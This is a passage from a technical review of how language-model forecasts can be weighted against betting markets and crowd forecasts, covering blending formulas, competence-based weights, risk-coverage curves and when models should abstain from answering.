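where $p$ is the bettor's probability of winning the bet and $r$ is the profit per pound staked. At odds that pay £1.50 of profit for each pound, a bettor who gives the event a 50% chance should stake a sixth of the bankroll. A bettor who gives it 40% should stake nothing, because the odds already imply 40%. However sure the bettor is of the event, the stake is zero if the market is just as sure. A Kelly stake is therefore a claim to have an advantage over the price.

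*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on this task with real bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received detailed historical data, built their own statistical forecasts and chose their bets before each day's matches. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8% of its bankroll, and only three of 25 runs ended in profit.

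These losses show that the models' stakes were too large for the advantage they had, and that on average the models overestimated how well they could do against the market. The rules required only one bet per match day, which could be for a penny, so a model with no advantage could have bet the minimum and finished the season with almost all its money. The losses don't prove that the models' probabilities were worse than the bookmakers', because the odds included a margin of about 5.3%, and a bettor with no skill would lose around 5% of the money staked.

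Other studies use "confidence" to mean a comparison with a market but don't test a separate confidence rating. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) divides the model's event probability by the market's and treats a larger ratio as greater confidence. In the rate-cut case, the ratio is 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 for a cut and 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 for no cut. This ratio is another measure of disagreement, so trading results based on it can't show whether an answer such as "80% confident" would help identify the questions on which the model beats the market.

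*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates markets in which agents based on Llama 3.1 8B bet on their stated confidence. An agent buys its predicted outcome only when its confidence is higher than the current price, and it spends more when the difference is larger. This treats stated confidence as the probability of the outcome, which is risky when models are overconfident. In Dai and Wang's experiments, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it stated 95% confidence. An agent with that record would, when 95% confident, buy a one-dollar contract at 90 cents and lose an average of five cents.

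### Football models against the bookmakers

The World Cup forecasts let us compare much stronger models with a strong reference. For each match, Schröder and colleagues collected the odds that 15 to 25 bookmakers offered just before kickoff. They removed each bookmaker's margin, took the median probability for each outcome and rescaled the three medians to add up to one. They compared these probabilities with forecasts that the models had made two hours before kickoff, using web search and the prompt that asked for probabilities first.

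Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.497, and the bookmakers had 0.498. The other six models did worse than the bookmakers, with scores between 0.500 and 0.529. Gemini's average advantage of 0.001 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.008, so there is no good evidence that it was better than the odds.

Gemini may have done so well partly by reading the odds. In forecasts made a day before kickoff, the models' stated reasons mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it. The narrow confidence interval also suggests that Gemini stayed close to the bookmakers' odds. For 104 matches, it implies that the advantage on a single match had a standard deviation of only about 0.036, which would be typical of forecasts two or three percentage points from the odds. If so, a desk that already had the odds would have learned little from Gemini.

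No published analysis seems to split the gap between the models and the bookmakers by stated confidence, but Gemini's forecasts were so close to the odds that such a split could find only a limited difference. If Gemini's advantages over the bookmakers on individual matches were roughly normally distributed, the average advantage would differ by only about 0.08 between the best and worst thirds, even if the matches were sorted by advantage with hindsight. Across the seven models, the Brier score was 0.197 lower in the most confident group of forecasts than in the least confident group. If the same was true of Gemini, the bookmakers' score would also have to be at least 0.12 lower in Gemini's most confident group than in its least confident group. Most of the fall in Gemini's error would therefore also appear in the bookmakers' error.

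Schröder and colleagues have released the forecasts and the combined bookmaker probabilities, so anyone could split the matches by confidence for all seven models. One tournament would provide only a weak test. With about 35 matches in each third, the difference in Gemini's advantage between its most and least confident thirds would have to be about 0.025 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Gemini's overall advantage was 0.001. Schröder and colleagues plan to add the English, German and Spanish leagues, which together play more than 1,000 matches a season. A season of similar forecasts would lower the detectable difference to about 0.008.

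## How can competence be estimated from past outcomes instead?

A desk that keeps its old forecasts can compare the model with the reference on questions that have already resolved, rather than rely on the model's stated confidence. It can use the results to decide how far to move the next reference forecast towards the model's. The results estimate how the model performs relative to the reference across a group of questions, so they can't distinguish one rate decision from another.

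### A worse forecast can improve a better one

With $f$, $g$ and $y$ again standing for the model's forecast, the reference forecast and the outcome, write $d = f - g$ for the disagreement and $e = g - y$ for the reference's error. A blend that moves a share $\lambda$ of the way from the reference to the model is $g + \lambda d$, so a weight of 0 keeps the reference and a weight of 1 replaces it. The blend's error is $e + \lambda d$, and its average loss is

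$$E[(e+\lambda d)^2] = E[e^2] + 2\lambda E[de] + \lambda^2 E[d^2].$$

This is a parabola in $\lambda$. Its lowest point gives the best weight and the combination value, which is the gain over the reference alone:

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{E[de]}{E[d^2]}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{E[de]^2}{E[d^2]}.$$

Whether the desk should move towards the model depends on $E[de]$, the average product of the disagreement and the reference's error. If the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high and above it when the market is too low, $E[de]$ is negative and the desk should move towards the model. If $E[de]$ is zero, no adjustment of this kind helps, however much the two forecasts differ. If it is positive, the best blend moves away from the model.

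Suppose that over many past questions $E[d^2]$ is 0.02, so the forecasts typically differ by about 14 points, and $E[de]$ is −0.004. The best weight on the model's forecast is then 0.2, and the gain is 0.0008. With the market at 70% and the model at 55%, the desk should publish 67%.

Replacing the market with this model ($\lambda = 1$) changes the loss by $2(-0.004) + 0.02$, an increase of 0.012. The model is therefore worse than the market on its own, but giving it a small weight still improves the market's forecast. In general, a model beats the reference on its own only if its best weight is above one half. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight lowers the loss (here, between 0 and 0.4). A plain average gives the model a weight of 0.5, which raises the loss by 0.001.

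### How the competence gate sets its weights

Tiwari and colleagues built a method based on these formulas, which they call a competence gate. They applied it to the same four models and 4,974 questions as their test of stated confidence. For each new question, the gate uses only earlier questions whose outcomes were known by the forecast date. It fits five weights that must add up to 1, one for the reference and one for each model, by minimising squared error on those earlier questions plus a small penalty on large weights.

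The gate does this fit twice, once on all past questions and once on only those with the same source of reference forecast, such as Polymarket. It then mixes the two sets of weights. The source-specific weights make up $n/(n+50)$ of the mixture, where $n$ is the number of resolved questions from that source, and the global weights make up the rest.

Suppose a single model has a global weight of 0.2 and a source-specific weight of 0.02. After 10 resolved questions from that source, the gate would give the model a weight of 0.17, combining a reference forecast of 70% and a model forecast of 55% into about 67.5%. After 450 questions, the weight would be 0.038 and the published forecast about 69.4%.

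This shrinkage towards the global weights is needed because fitted weights are noisy. If the market's Brier score in the worked example is 0.08, and the size of its errors is unrelated to the size of the disagreement, estimating one weight from $n$ questions adds about $0.08/n$ to the expected loss. At 100 questions that is 0.0008, which cancels the whole gain. Using four models means fitting four free weights, with roughly four times the noise. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, reports that simple averages of quantity forecasts often beat more complicated weighted combinations, and this noise helps to explain why.

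About 21% of the weights were negative. If two models share an error, subtracting part of one model's forecast from the other's can remove it, so a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad. When Tiwari and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more, the Brier score worsened from 0.0732 to 0.0739.

Because of the negative weights, about 2% of the blended forecasts fell below 0 or above 1, and the gate clips these to 0 or 1. It then recalibrates the blended forecasts with isotonic regression, which maps forecasts to past frequencies using a curve that never slopes downwards. The gate fits this curve to the blended forecasts as they stood at the time, because recomputing them with later weights would let information from later outcomes into the test.

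With fewer than 150 resolved outcomes overall, the gate returns the reference forecast unchanged. If there is enough history overall but none for a given source, the gate uses the global weights. Recalibration starts only after 150 blended forecasts have resolved.

### Why one weight for every source is wasteful

Suppose half of a desk's questions come from a busy market, where the model adds nothing, and half from a thin market, where the model's best weight is 0.4. In both, $E[d^2]$ is 0.02. The best single weight across the two markets is 0.2, which gains 0.0024 on the thin market but loses 0.0008 on the busy one, for an average gain of 0.0008. With separate weights, the desk gives the model zero weight on the busy market and gains 0.0032 on the thin one, which doubles the average gain to 0.0016.

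Tiwari and colleagues prove the general version. If a share $\pi_k$ of questions comes from source $k$, with best weight $\lambda_k^*$, the extra gain over the best global weight $\lambda_G^*$ is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, E_k[d^2]\,(\lambda_k^* - \lambda_G^*)^2.$$

This can't be negative, but it assumes that the desk knows the best weights exactly. If the desk has to estimate them, the noise in small sources can cancel the benefit.

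### What the gate gained, and where

The best single model had a Brier loss 24.94% higher than the calibrated reference. Even so, the gate had a loss 3.35% lower than the reference (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%), at 0.0732 compared with 0.0757. Recalibration alone doesn't explain the improvement, since applying isotonic regression to the reference without any model only lowered the loss to 0.0756.

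A single set of weights for all sources, with the same recalibration, would have produced 0.00145 of the 0.00254 gain. Source-specific weights added the other 0.00109, with an interval of 0.00033 to 0.00186. Tiwari and colleagues had decided in advance that gains below 0.001 were too small to matter in practice, so they treat this additional gain as secondary.

The gains varied a great deal between sources:

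| Source of reference forecast | Questions | Reference's Brier score | Gain from the gate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (real-money market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Manifold (play-money market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| ForecastBench (crowd questions) | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
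| FRED (economic data) | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
| Yahoo Finance (stock prices) | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.0003 | −0.0002 to 0.0009 |
| DBnomics (weather) | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.0001 | −0.0005 to 0.0008 |
| ACLED (conflict events) | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.0059 | −0.0006 to 0.0124 |
| Wikipedia | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.0044 | −0.0011 to 0.0099 |

Polymarket questions made up 38% of the set but only about 6% of the total gain. A desk that works mainly with real-money markets should therefore expect much less than 3.35% from models like these.

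A poor reference score doesn't guarantee a large gain. The reference was weakest on stock prices, but the gate gained almost nothing there, presumably because the models couldn't predict them either. The ForecastBench crowds scored slightly better than Polymarket, but the models could improve on the crowds' forecasts much more. The references were scored on different questions, so their scores partly reflect how hard the questions were.

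Tiwari and colleagues also looked at participation, measured by trading volume and number of traders for markets and by number of forecasters for crowds. The models' combined weight averaged 0.202 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.029 in the quarter with the most. This drop doesn't clearly show that models have less to add to busy markets, because the gate's weights depend only on a question's source and date. Tiwari and colleagues ranked participation within each source, so every source should be about equally common in each quarter. The drop must then come mostly from dates, with busier questions tending to arrive when the gate was giving the models less weight.

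In a separate, more convincing test, one weight for the models' average forecast was fitted for each quarter on the earliest 80% of questions and tried on the rest. The gain over the uncalibrated reference fell steadily as participation rose, from 0.0020 in the quarter with the least participation to 0.0001 in the quarter with the most, where the interval included zero. Questions with more participation may also differ in other ways, so participation itself may not be the cause.

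Four more elaborate methods did about as well as the gate. They could also use how far the models disagreed with each other and with the reference, how extreme the reference was, and how long remained until the outcome. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.0730 to 0.0732, and none was distinguishable from the gate's. None used stated confidence as an input. A desk could let the model's weight vary with its confidence and check whether the blend improves. This would test confidence more fairly than counting wins, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report such a test.

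The study set aside 1,173 later questions, starting in late February 2026, as a final check. The gain on these was 0.0023, close to the original figure, but its interval, −0.0004 to 0.0049, included zero. The questions covered 947 separate events, and by the study's own calculation about 1,800 were needed. The result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the first one.

### A stronger system against market prices

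The four models in that study were small or ageing and couldn't search for news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent looks up the points they disagree on. A last step moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge.

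Alur and colleagues blended the system's forecasts with market prices, using non-negative weights that added up to 1. On a set of liquid markets in politics, economics and technology, with 322 questions forecast at five dates each, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. The best blend gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67, and scored 0.106. Adding the system's forecasts therefore improved on the market's score by about 0.005, even though the system alone scored 0.015 worse than the market.

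That is more than ten times the gain on Polymarket in the other study, and search is a likely reason. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Alur and colleagues measured the gain against raw prices. Some of it may come from recalibrating those prices, which a desk could have done without a model. The interval for the system's weight is also wide, 0.12 to 0.47, and may need to be wider still if it was calculated as though five forecasts of the same event were independent.

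On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the weights were reversed, with 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the market. Blending didn't help, as the system scored 0.075 alone and the blend scored 0.079. But Alur and colleagues also report 0.075 for the system when it had been shown the market price. If these are the same forecasts, blending in the price may have added nothing because the system had already used it.

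A second forecast sometimes adds nothing. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) treats a prediction market, usually the reference, as the second forecast. The reference is FluSight, an ensemble of flu forecasts from many research teams. The blend with the best Brier score gave the market no weight. The analysis covered only 16 markets, but it shows why a desk should estimate the weight of a second forecast before assuming that it helps.

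### Should the model see the reference first?

A model that sees the market price before forecasting will usually score better. The desk's final forecast may not improve, though, because the desk already has the price.

In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, showing models the reference halved their combination value. A move of the same fraction towards the reference on every question can't explain this loss, because the desk could have undone it by giving the models a larger weight. Shrinking every $d$ by the same factor changes the top and bottom of the gain formula equally, so the gain stays the same. The average disagreement fell by 43%, so a uniform move would have raised the models' combined weight from 0.133 to about 0.23, but the weight fell to 0.063. The remaining disagreement was therefore less closely related to the reference's mistakes, which suggests that the models lost some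 useful disagreements along with the bad ones.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, are more positive about showing the price. They studied 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would use a certain word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 received recent news and the transcript of the previous call, and in some versions the market price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
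|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.1991 |
| Model with the price as one more piece of information | 0.1674 |
| Model told to start from the price and revise it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to treat the price as a starting point worked much better than just including it in the prompt. But the revised forecast was still worse than the price, and only the blend improved on it. That improvement was 0.0010, with no confidence interval, on words from just 70 earnings calls.

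These scores don't show that the model should see the price, because Kim and colleagues don't report a blend of the market with the model's independent forecast. By the formulas above, even with its poor score of 0.1991, that forecast would have produced the same gain of 0.0010 if its best weight had been only about 0.11. A desk therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the model gives a better second opinion with or without seeing the price.

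Alur and colleagues leave a similar gap. Showing their system the market price improved its score on the ForecastBench markets from 0.085 to 0.075, well ahead of the market's 0.096. A strong system can evidently make good use of a price, but they don't compare this result with a fitted blend of the price and the forecast the system made without seeing it.

Keeping a model's forecasts close to the reference can make them less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models use companies' quarterly reports to forecast earnings per share. In one version the models gave a figure directly, and in the other they gave an adjustment to the average analyst forecast. Asking for an adjustment raised the share of forecasts inside the range of analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error against actual earnings.

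That increase of 10.8 in earnings per share is suspiciously large. The prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so either the analysts' averages were far off for some companies or some models ignored the limit. A few extreme cases may account for most of the increase. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst hardly changed, although fewer beat the best analyst. The models saw the analysts' average in both versions, so the experiment tests the form of the answer and can't show whether seeing the reference does harm.

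A desk with enough history to fit weights is safer collecting the model's independent forecast first. It can still show the model the price afterwards, record a second forecast, and use the outcomes to decide which of the two to weight.

### The same idea in human crowds

This problem arose earlier in research on human forecasters. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) argue that past scores, the natural basis for weighting people in a crowd, separate them poorly. Forecasts within a crowd are usually highly correlated, so nearly everyone does well or badly on the same events. This shared difficulty also makes a model's own error a poor guide to its advantage over the reference forecast.

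A person's competence can be estimated from their contribution to a crowd, which is the crowd's average score with them minus its average score without them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Suppose three people in a crowd of four say an event is 90% likely and one says 50%. The average forecast is 80%, or 90% without the dissenter. If the event doesn't happen, the crowd scores 36 with the dissenter and 19 without, so the dissenter contributes 17 points. If it does happen, the scores are 96 and 99, a contribution of −3. Even though the dissenter only says 50%, their average contribution will be positive if events like this one happen less than 85% of the time.

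Budescu and Chen then drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. With 1,233 volunteers forecasting current events, this method beat both the unweighted average and weights based on people's own past scores. They found the same with professional forecasts of economic indicators from the European Central Bank.

Contribution is similar to combination value, since both credit a forecaster for improving a group forecast. The result is useful support for the approach because it comes from live forecasts that people made over a long period. It doesn't show how much adding a language model would improve a market forecast, which is a much stronger reference than the forecast of a volunteer crowd.

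### What kind of history the desk needs

The most obvious drawback is having to wait for outcomes. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) points out that weighting by expertise usually requires resolved questions and a consistent pool of forecasters. Human crowds may need less of this data than expected. In *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) report that contribution weights still worked well in a multi-year geopolitical tournament when calculated with fewer forecasters and less information about past performance.

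Language models pose a different problem because developers replace them every few months, and a weight fitted on one version may not suit the next. The desk can build up a history quickly by running the new version on old questions, but only those about events after the model's training data ends, because that data may contain the answers to earlier ones. If the model can search, the results may also reveal answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the intended date, although in their tests this made little difference to the scores.

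The past questions also have to resemble the new ones, and coming from the same platform isn't enough. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search the web but didn't see prices. Just after opening, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score about 17% lower than the market's, and three other models also beat it. Just before closing, every model's score was at least 70% higher than the market's. A weight fitted mostly on newly opened markets would therefore be far too high for markets about to close.

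The pattern was similar for market prices. Seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was within ten points of 50%, but all ten did much worse than the market when the price was above 90% or below 10%. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, Claude's forecast was better 81% of the time in markets near 50%, but only 20% of the time in markets near certainty.

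Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the five forecasts for each market share one outcome. 73% of the markets resolved "no", so if early prices were generally too high, a desk could have made some of the same gains by lowering them without a model. The differences are still large enough that a desk should at least check whether its weights still work at different stages of a market. Tiwari and colleagues gained very little from more elaborate methods that could adjust for time remaining and extreme prices, but their models could not search, so they had less chance of finding news before a thin market reacted.

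Adding questions to the history as soon as they resolve can also bias it. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve in June only if the minister resigns. In June, the desk's resolved questions will therefore include too many events that happened, and weights fitted on them will favour whichever forecaster tends to give higher probabilities. The desk can avoid this by adding each question only after its original deadline has passed, but this means waiting longer.

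## Which signal should decide when the model abstains?

A desk abstains when it withholds the model's forecast. This happens when the fitted weight on that forecast is zero, since the desk then publishes the reference forecast alone. Some desks have to decide question by question whether to abstain, perhaps because running the model is expensive or because there is no reference forecast to blend with. The right signal depends on what replaces the model's forecast. The desk needs to predict the model's own error if it would publish nothing instead, and the model's advantage over the reference forecast if it would publish that.

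### Withholding an answer and handing it over

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea of a classifier that can decline to answer to work by Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers only when its chance of being right is above a threshold, which depends on the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and 0.2 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so it is the better choice when $p$ is above 80%.

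The penalty for abstaining is often hard to quantify. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener avoided this problem by studying the trade-off between risk, the average loss on the questions answered, and coverage, the share of questions answered. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets the user choose an acceptable risk. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its method could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the model's top five guesses only 2% of the time, while answering for almost 60% of the images. With SelectiveNet, the user instead chooses the coverage, and training concentrates on the cases the network will answer.

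A desk without a reference forecast can use the same approach. If the model is calibrated, a forecast of $f$ has an expected Brier score of $f(1-f)$. A desk that will accept an expected score of at most 0.16 should then publish forecasts of 20% or lower and 80% or higher, and withhold the rest. It will publish mostly on easy questions, which may be fine if its readers would rather have no forecast than a vague one.

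Learning to defer differs from abstention because someone else answers when the model doesn't. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model that can either predict or pass the case to an expert, and they adapt it to that expert. A forecasting desk with a reference forecast also has another answer to use. It should defer to the reference when the model's expected advantage over it is zero or negative, even if the model's own error is likely to be small.

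### A risk-coverage curve for five questions

Suppose a model has forecast five questions, and the desk sorts them from the highest stated confidence to the lowest. The losses are invented:

| Place in the order | Model's loss | Average loss so far | Reference's loss | Model's advantage | Average advantage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.030 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.020 |
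| 3 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.36 | +0.11 | +0.023 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.16 | +0.07 | +0.035 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.150 | 0.49 | +0.13 | +0.054 |

The third column gives the risk-coverage curve. If the desk uses the model only on the first question, coverage is 20% and the average loss is 0.04. The average loss falls to 0.025 at 40% coverage, rises to 0.10 at 60%, barely changes at 80% and reaches 0.15 when the desk uses the model on every question. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of these five values, about 0.083. A random order would give an AURC of 0.15 on average, and the best possible order would give 0.066, so stated confidence is a good guide to the model's own error here.

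When a desk has a reference forecast, the loss to average is the model's loss minus the reference's, which is the advantage with its sign reversed. The relative AURC is therefore the average of the last column with its sign reversed, about −0.012. Lower is still better, and a random order would average −0.054. Ordering from highest confidence to lowest, which did well on the model's own error, is therefore much worse than random at finding where the model has an advantage. Ordering from lowest confidence to highest would give −0.092, close to the best possible −0.096.

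AURC scores an ordering of questions but doesn't determine where the desk should stop using the model. In the reversed order, the average advantage on questions where the model is used is highest, at 0.13, when the desk uses it only on the first. Averaged over all five questions, that gain is 0.026, compared with 0.062 for using the model on the first three and 0.054 for using it on all five. The desk should stop after the third question because the model's advantage is negative on the last two.

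### When a small weight is better than a yes-or-no choice

A desk that can blend forecasts doesn't have to choose between them. As before, $\lambda^*$ is the best weight on the model and $E[d^2]$ is the average squared disagreement. Compared with the best blend, keeping the reference forgoes a gain of $E[d^2]\lambda^{*2}$, and switching to the model forgoes $E[d^2](1-\lambda^*)^2$.

In the earlier example, where the best weight was 0.2 and $E[d^2]$ was 0.02, a desk that had to choose between the model and the reference would be right to keep the reference, but it would miss the 0.0008 gain from giving the model a small weight. For the same $E[d^2]$, the loss from having to choose is largest, at 0.005, when the best weight is one half.

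A yes-or-no choice can beat a single weight if a signal separates questions on which the model should get full weight from those on which it should get none. With equal numbers of each and the same $E[d^2]$, perfect sorting would gain 0.01 on average, against 0.005 for a constant weight of 0.5. But full weight was far from warranted for the four models in the competence study, whose combined weight averaged about 0.20 even in the quarter of questions with the least participation. For models like these, it is more useful to decide how much weight to give, with zero as the limiting case.

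### Which signal finds the blend's gains?

Tiwari and colleagues tested several signals on the forecasts from their competence gate, which blends the reference with the four models using weights fitted on past outcomes. For each question, they took the loss of the calibrated reference minus the loss of the blended forecast. They then ordered the questions by each signal and calculated the relative AURC:

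| Order of questions | Relative AURC | Share of questions that could hold all the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.00254 | 100% |
| Stated confidence, direction learned from history | −0.00295 | 85% |
| Model's estimate of its chance of winning | −0.00372 | 63% |
| Outcome-estimated competence | −0.00502 | 38% |

The last column gives the share $s$ of questions that would produce each AURC if the whole gain were spread evenly over the first $s$ of the order and the rest gained nothing. If the average gain is $m$, the relative AURC in that case is $-m(1+\ln(1/s))$. A smaller share is better, and it was 38% for outcome-estimated competence and 85% for stated confidence. The difference between those two AURCs was 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0014 to 0.0028.

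Much of the competence score's advantage over a random order may come from differences between question sources. The gate gained much more on some sources than on others. Sorting the questions by their source's average gain, and at random within each source, would give a relative AURC of about −0.0044, which is three-quarters of the way from the random order's result to the competence score's. This overstates how well sorting by source would work in practice, because it uses gains that nobody knew in advance. Still, a short list of sources on which the model has helped before may be nearly as useful as a score for each question.

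The paper also lists an "oracle" at −0.00636 without defining it, but this is almost certainly not the best possible score. The gain had a standard deviation of about 0.038 across events, roughly 15 times its average, so sorting events by the gains themselves would give a score lower than −0.00636.

None of these figures shows that abstaining would have improved the forecasts. The blend beat the reference on average across all questions, and leaving some out would raise the total gain only if the blend did worse than the reference on those questions. Even on the sources with the smallest gains, the average gain was just above zero, so skipping the models there would mainly have saved computing time.

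### Conditions that anyone can observe

Forecasters were choosing questions by simple observable conditions before anyone tested stated confidence for this purpose. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for news, makes several forecasts and combines them. On average it was nearly as accurate as the crowd, and in some settings it was more accurate. Those settings could be identified without asking the model how sure it was.

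Lee and colleagues treat the problem as a choice among forecasting from what the model already knows, searching the web first, and deferring to the market price. The table shows how two of their ten models did on Kalshi markets. Skill is the Brier skill score with the market as the baseline, so a positive figure means the model beat the market. The figures without search come from subtracting the reported effect of search.

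| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | −0.022 | +0.167 | +0.125 | +0.085 |
| 25% | −0.319 | +0.059 | −0.203 | −0.095 |
| 50% | −0.676 | −0.136 | −0.474 | −0.344 |
| 75% | −0.981 | −0.165 | −0.682 | −0.595 |
| Just before closing | −2.212 | −0.829 | −1.853 | −0.960 |

A desk using Claude would have done best by searching in the first quarter of a market's life and deferring to the market from the halfway point on. With GPT-5.2, it would have done best by forecasting without search just after opening and deferring at every later point. Search helped most just before closing, but both models were still far behind the market then, so the desk had no reason to use either. Near closing, a very negative skill score can reflect a small difference in Brier score. If the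 market's Brier score is 0.02 and the model's is 0.036, the model's skill is −0.8 even though the difference is only 0.016.

Claude's skill with search also fell from +0.301 when the price was within ten points of 50% to −0.692 when the price was more than 40 points away. Prices tend to move towards 0% or 100% as a market approaches its close, so this drop may be partly the same effect.

Search helped all ten models on economics and sports but hurt seven of them on politics, where GPT-5.2's skill fell from −0.005 to −0.484. Claude's skill also differed with the number of searches. It was +0.109 when Claude searched four to seven times and −0.115 when it searched 13 times or more, probably in part because it searched more on harder questions.

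Anyone who bases a rule on these patterns is choosing it after seeing the results. Lee and colleagues propose training a system to choose between the three options but haven't tested one. They also found that the models' errors correlated with the market's at only 0.19 to 0.41. Shared difficulty therefore explains only part of the models' errors on these markets, and a good signal of a model's own error might have helped to predict its advantage over the market. They don't report whether stated confidence helped to predict that advantage.

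### Do models act on their own confidence?

A desk could instead explain the stakes to the model and let it decide whether to answer. The model would need a usable estimate of its chance of being right and would have to apply it to that decision. Kumaran's finding that confidence ratings predict commitment better than correctness suggests some connection between confidence and action, but it doesn't show that models adjust to the stakes.

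In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling the models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

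The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On a very hard exam benchmark with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But the stated confidence was still too high to make answering worthwhile, since every score was negative and a model that never answered would have scored zero.

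Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that asks for a confidence rating, announces rewards for right answers and for abstaining, and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, the researchers made it guess anyway, so they could check whether it had withheld right or wrong answers. They then subtracted the abstention rate on right answers from the rate on wrong answers. They compared the prompt with an external threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answered equally many questions. The difference in abstention rates was larger with the prompt for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and Llama 3 8B (0.49 against 0.28), but larger with the threshold for GPT-5 mini (0.48 against 0.44).

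Asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence also kept it from abstaining too often. Without that part of the prompt, it answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and the difference in abstention rates fell to 0.30.

In the same experiments, GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs only loosely. With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, it should answer when it is more than 70% sure. Raising the penalty to 100 moves that threshold to 99.4%, but the share of errors the model withheld went from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a much larger effect, with the model withholding 78% of its errors. But it still gave 68% of the answers it had right, although abstaining was now worth 40 times as much as a correct answer. The prompt can make abstention better targeted, but the desk can't set the threshold by announcing payoffs.

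High abstention can also come from the prompt's wording alone. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 training checkpoints of four open models a rule under which abstaining earned $t$ points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although the rule calls for more abstention at higher thresholds. The 91% rate alone therefore doesn't show that the models were following the rule.

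Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, their response to the threshold averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Training didn't reliably fix the problem either. One model learned to abstain at two stated thresholds, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%.

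A threshold outside the model avoids these failures, but it needs suitable data. Moon took the model's probability that its own answer was correct and recalibrated it on labelled questions. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answered 46% of questions, compared with 7% under the abstention wording, and scored higher. When Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set with more obscure facts, the model scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by never answering.

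### Invented evidence

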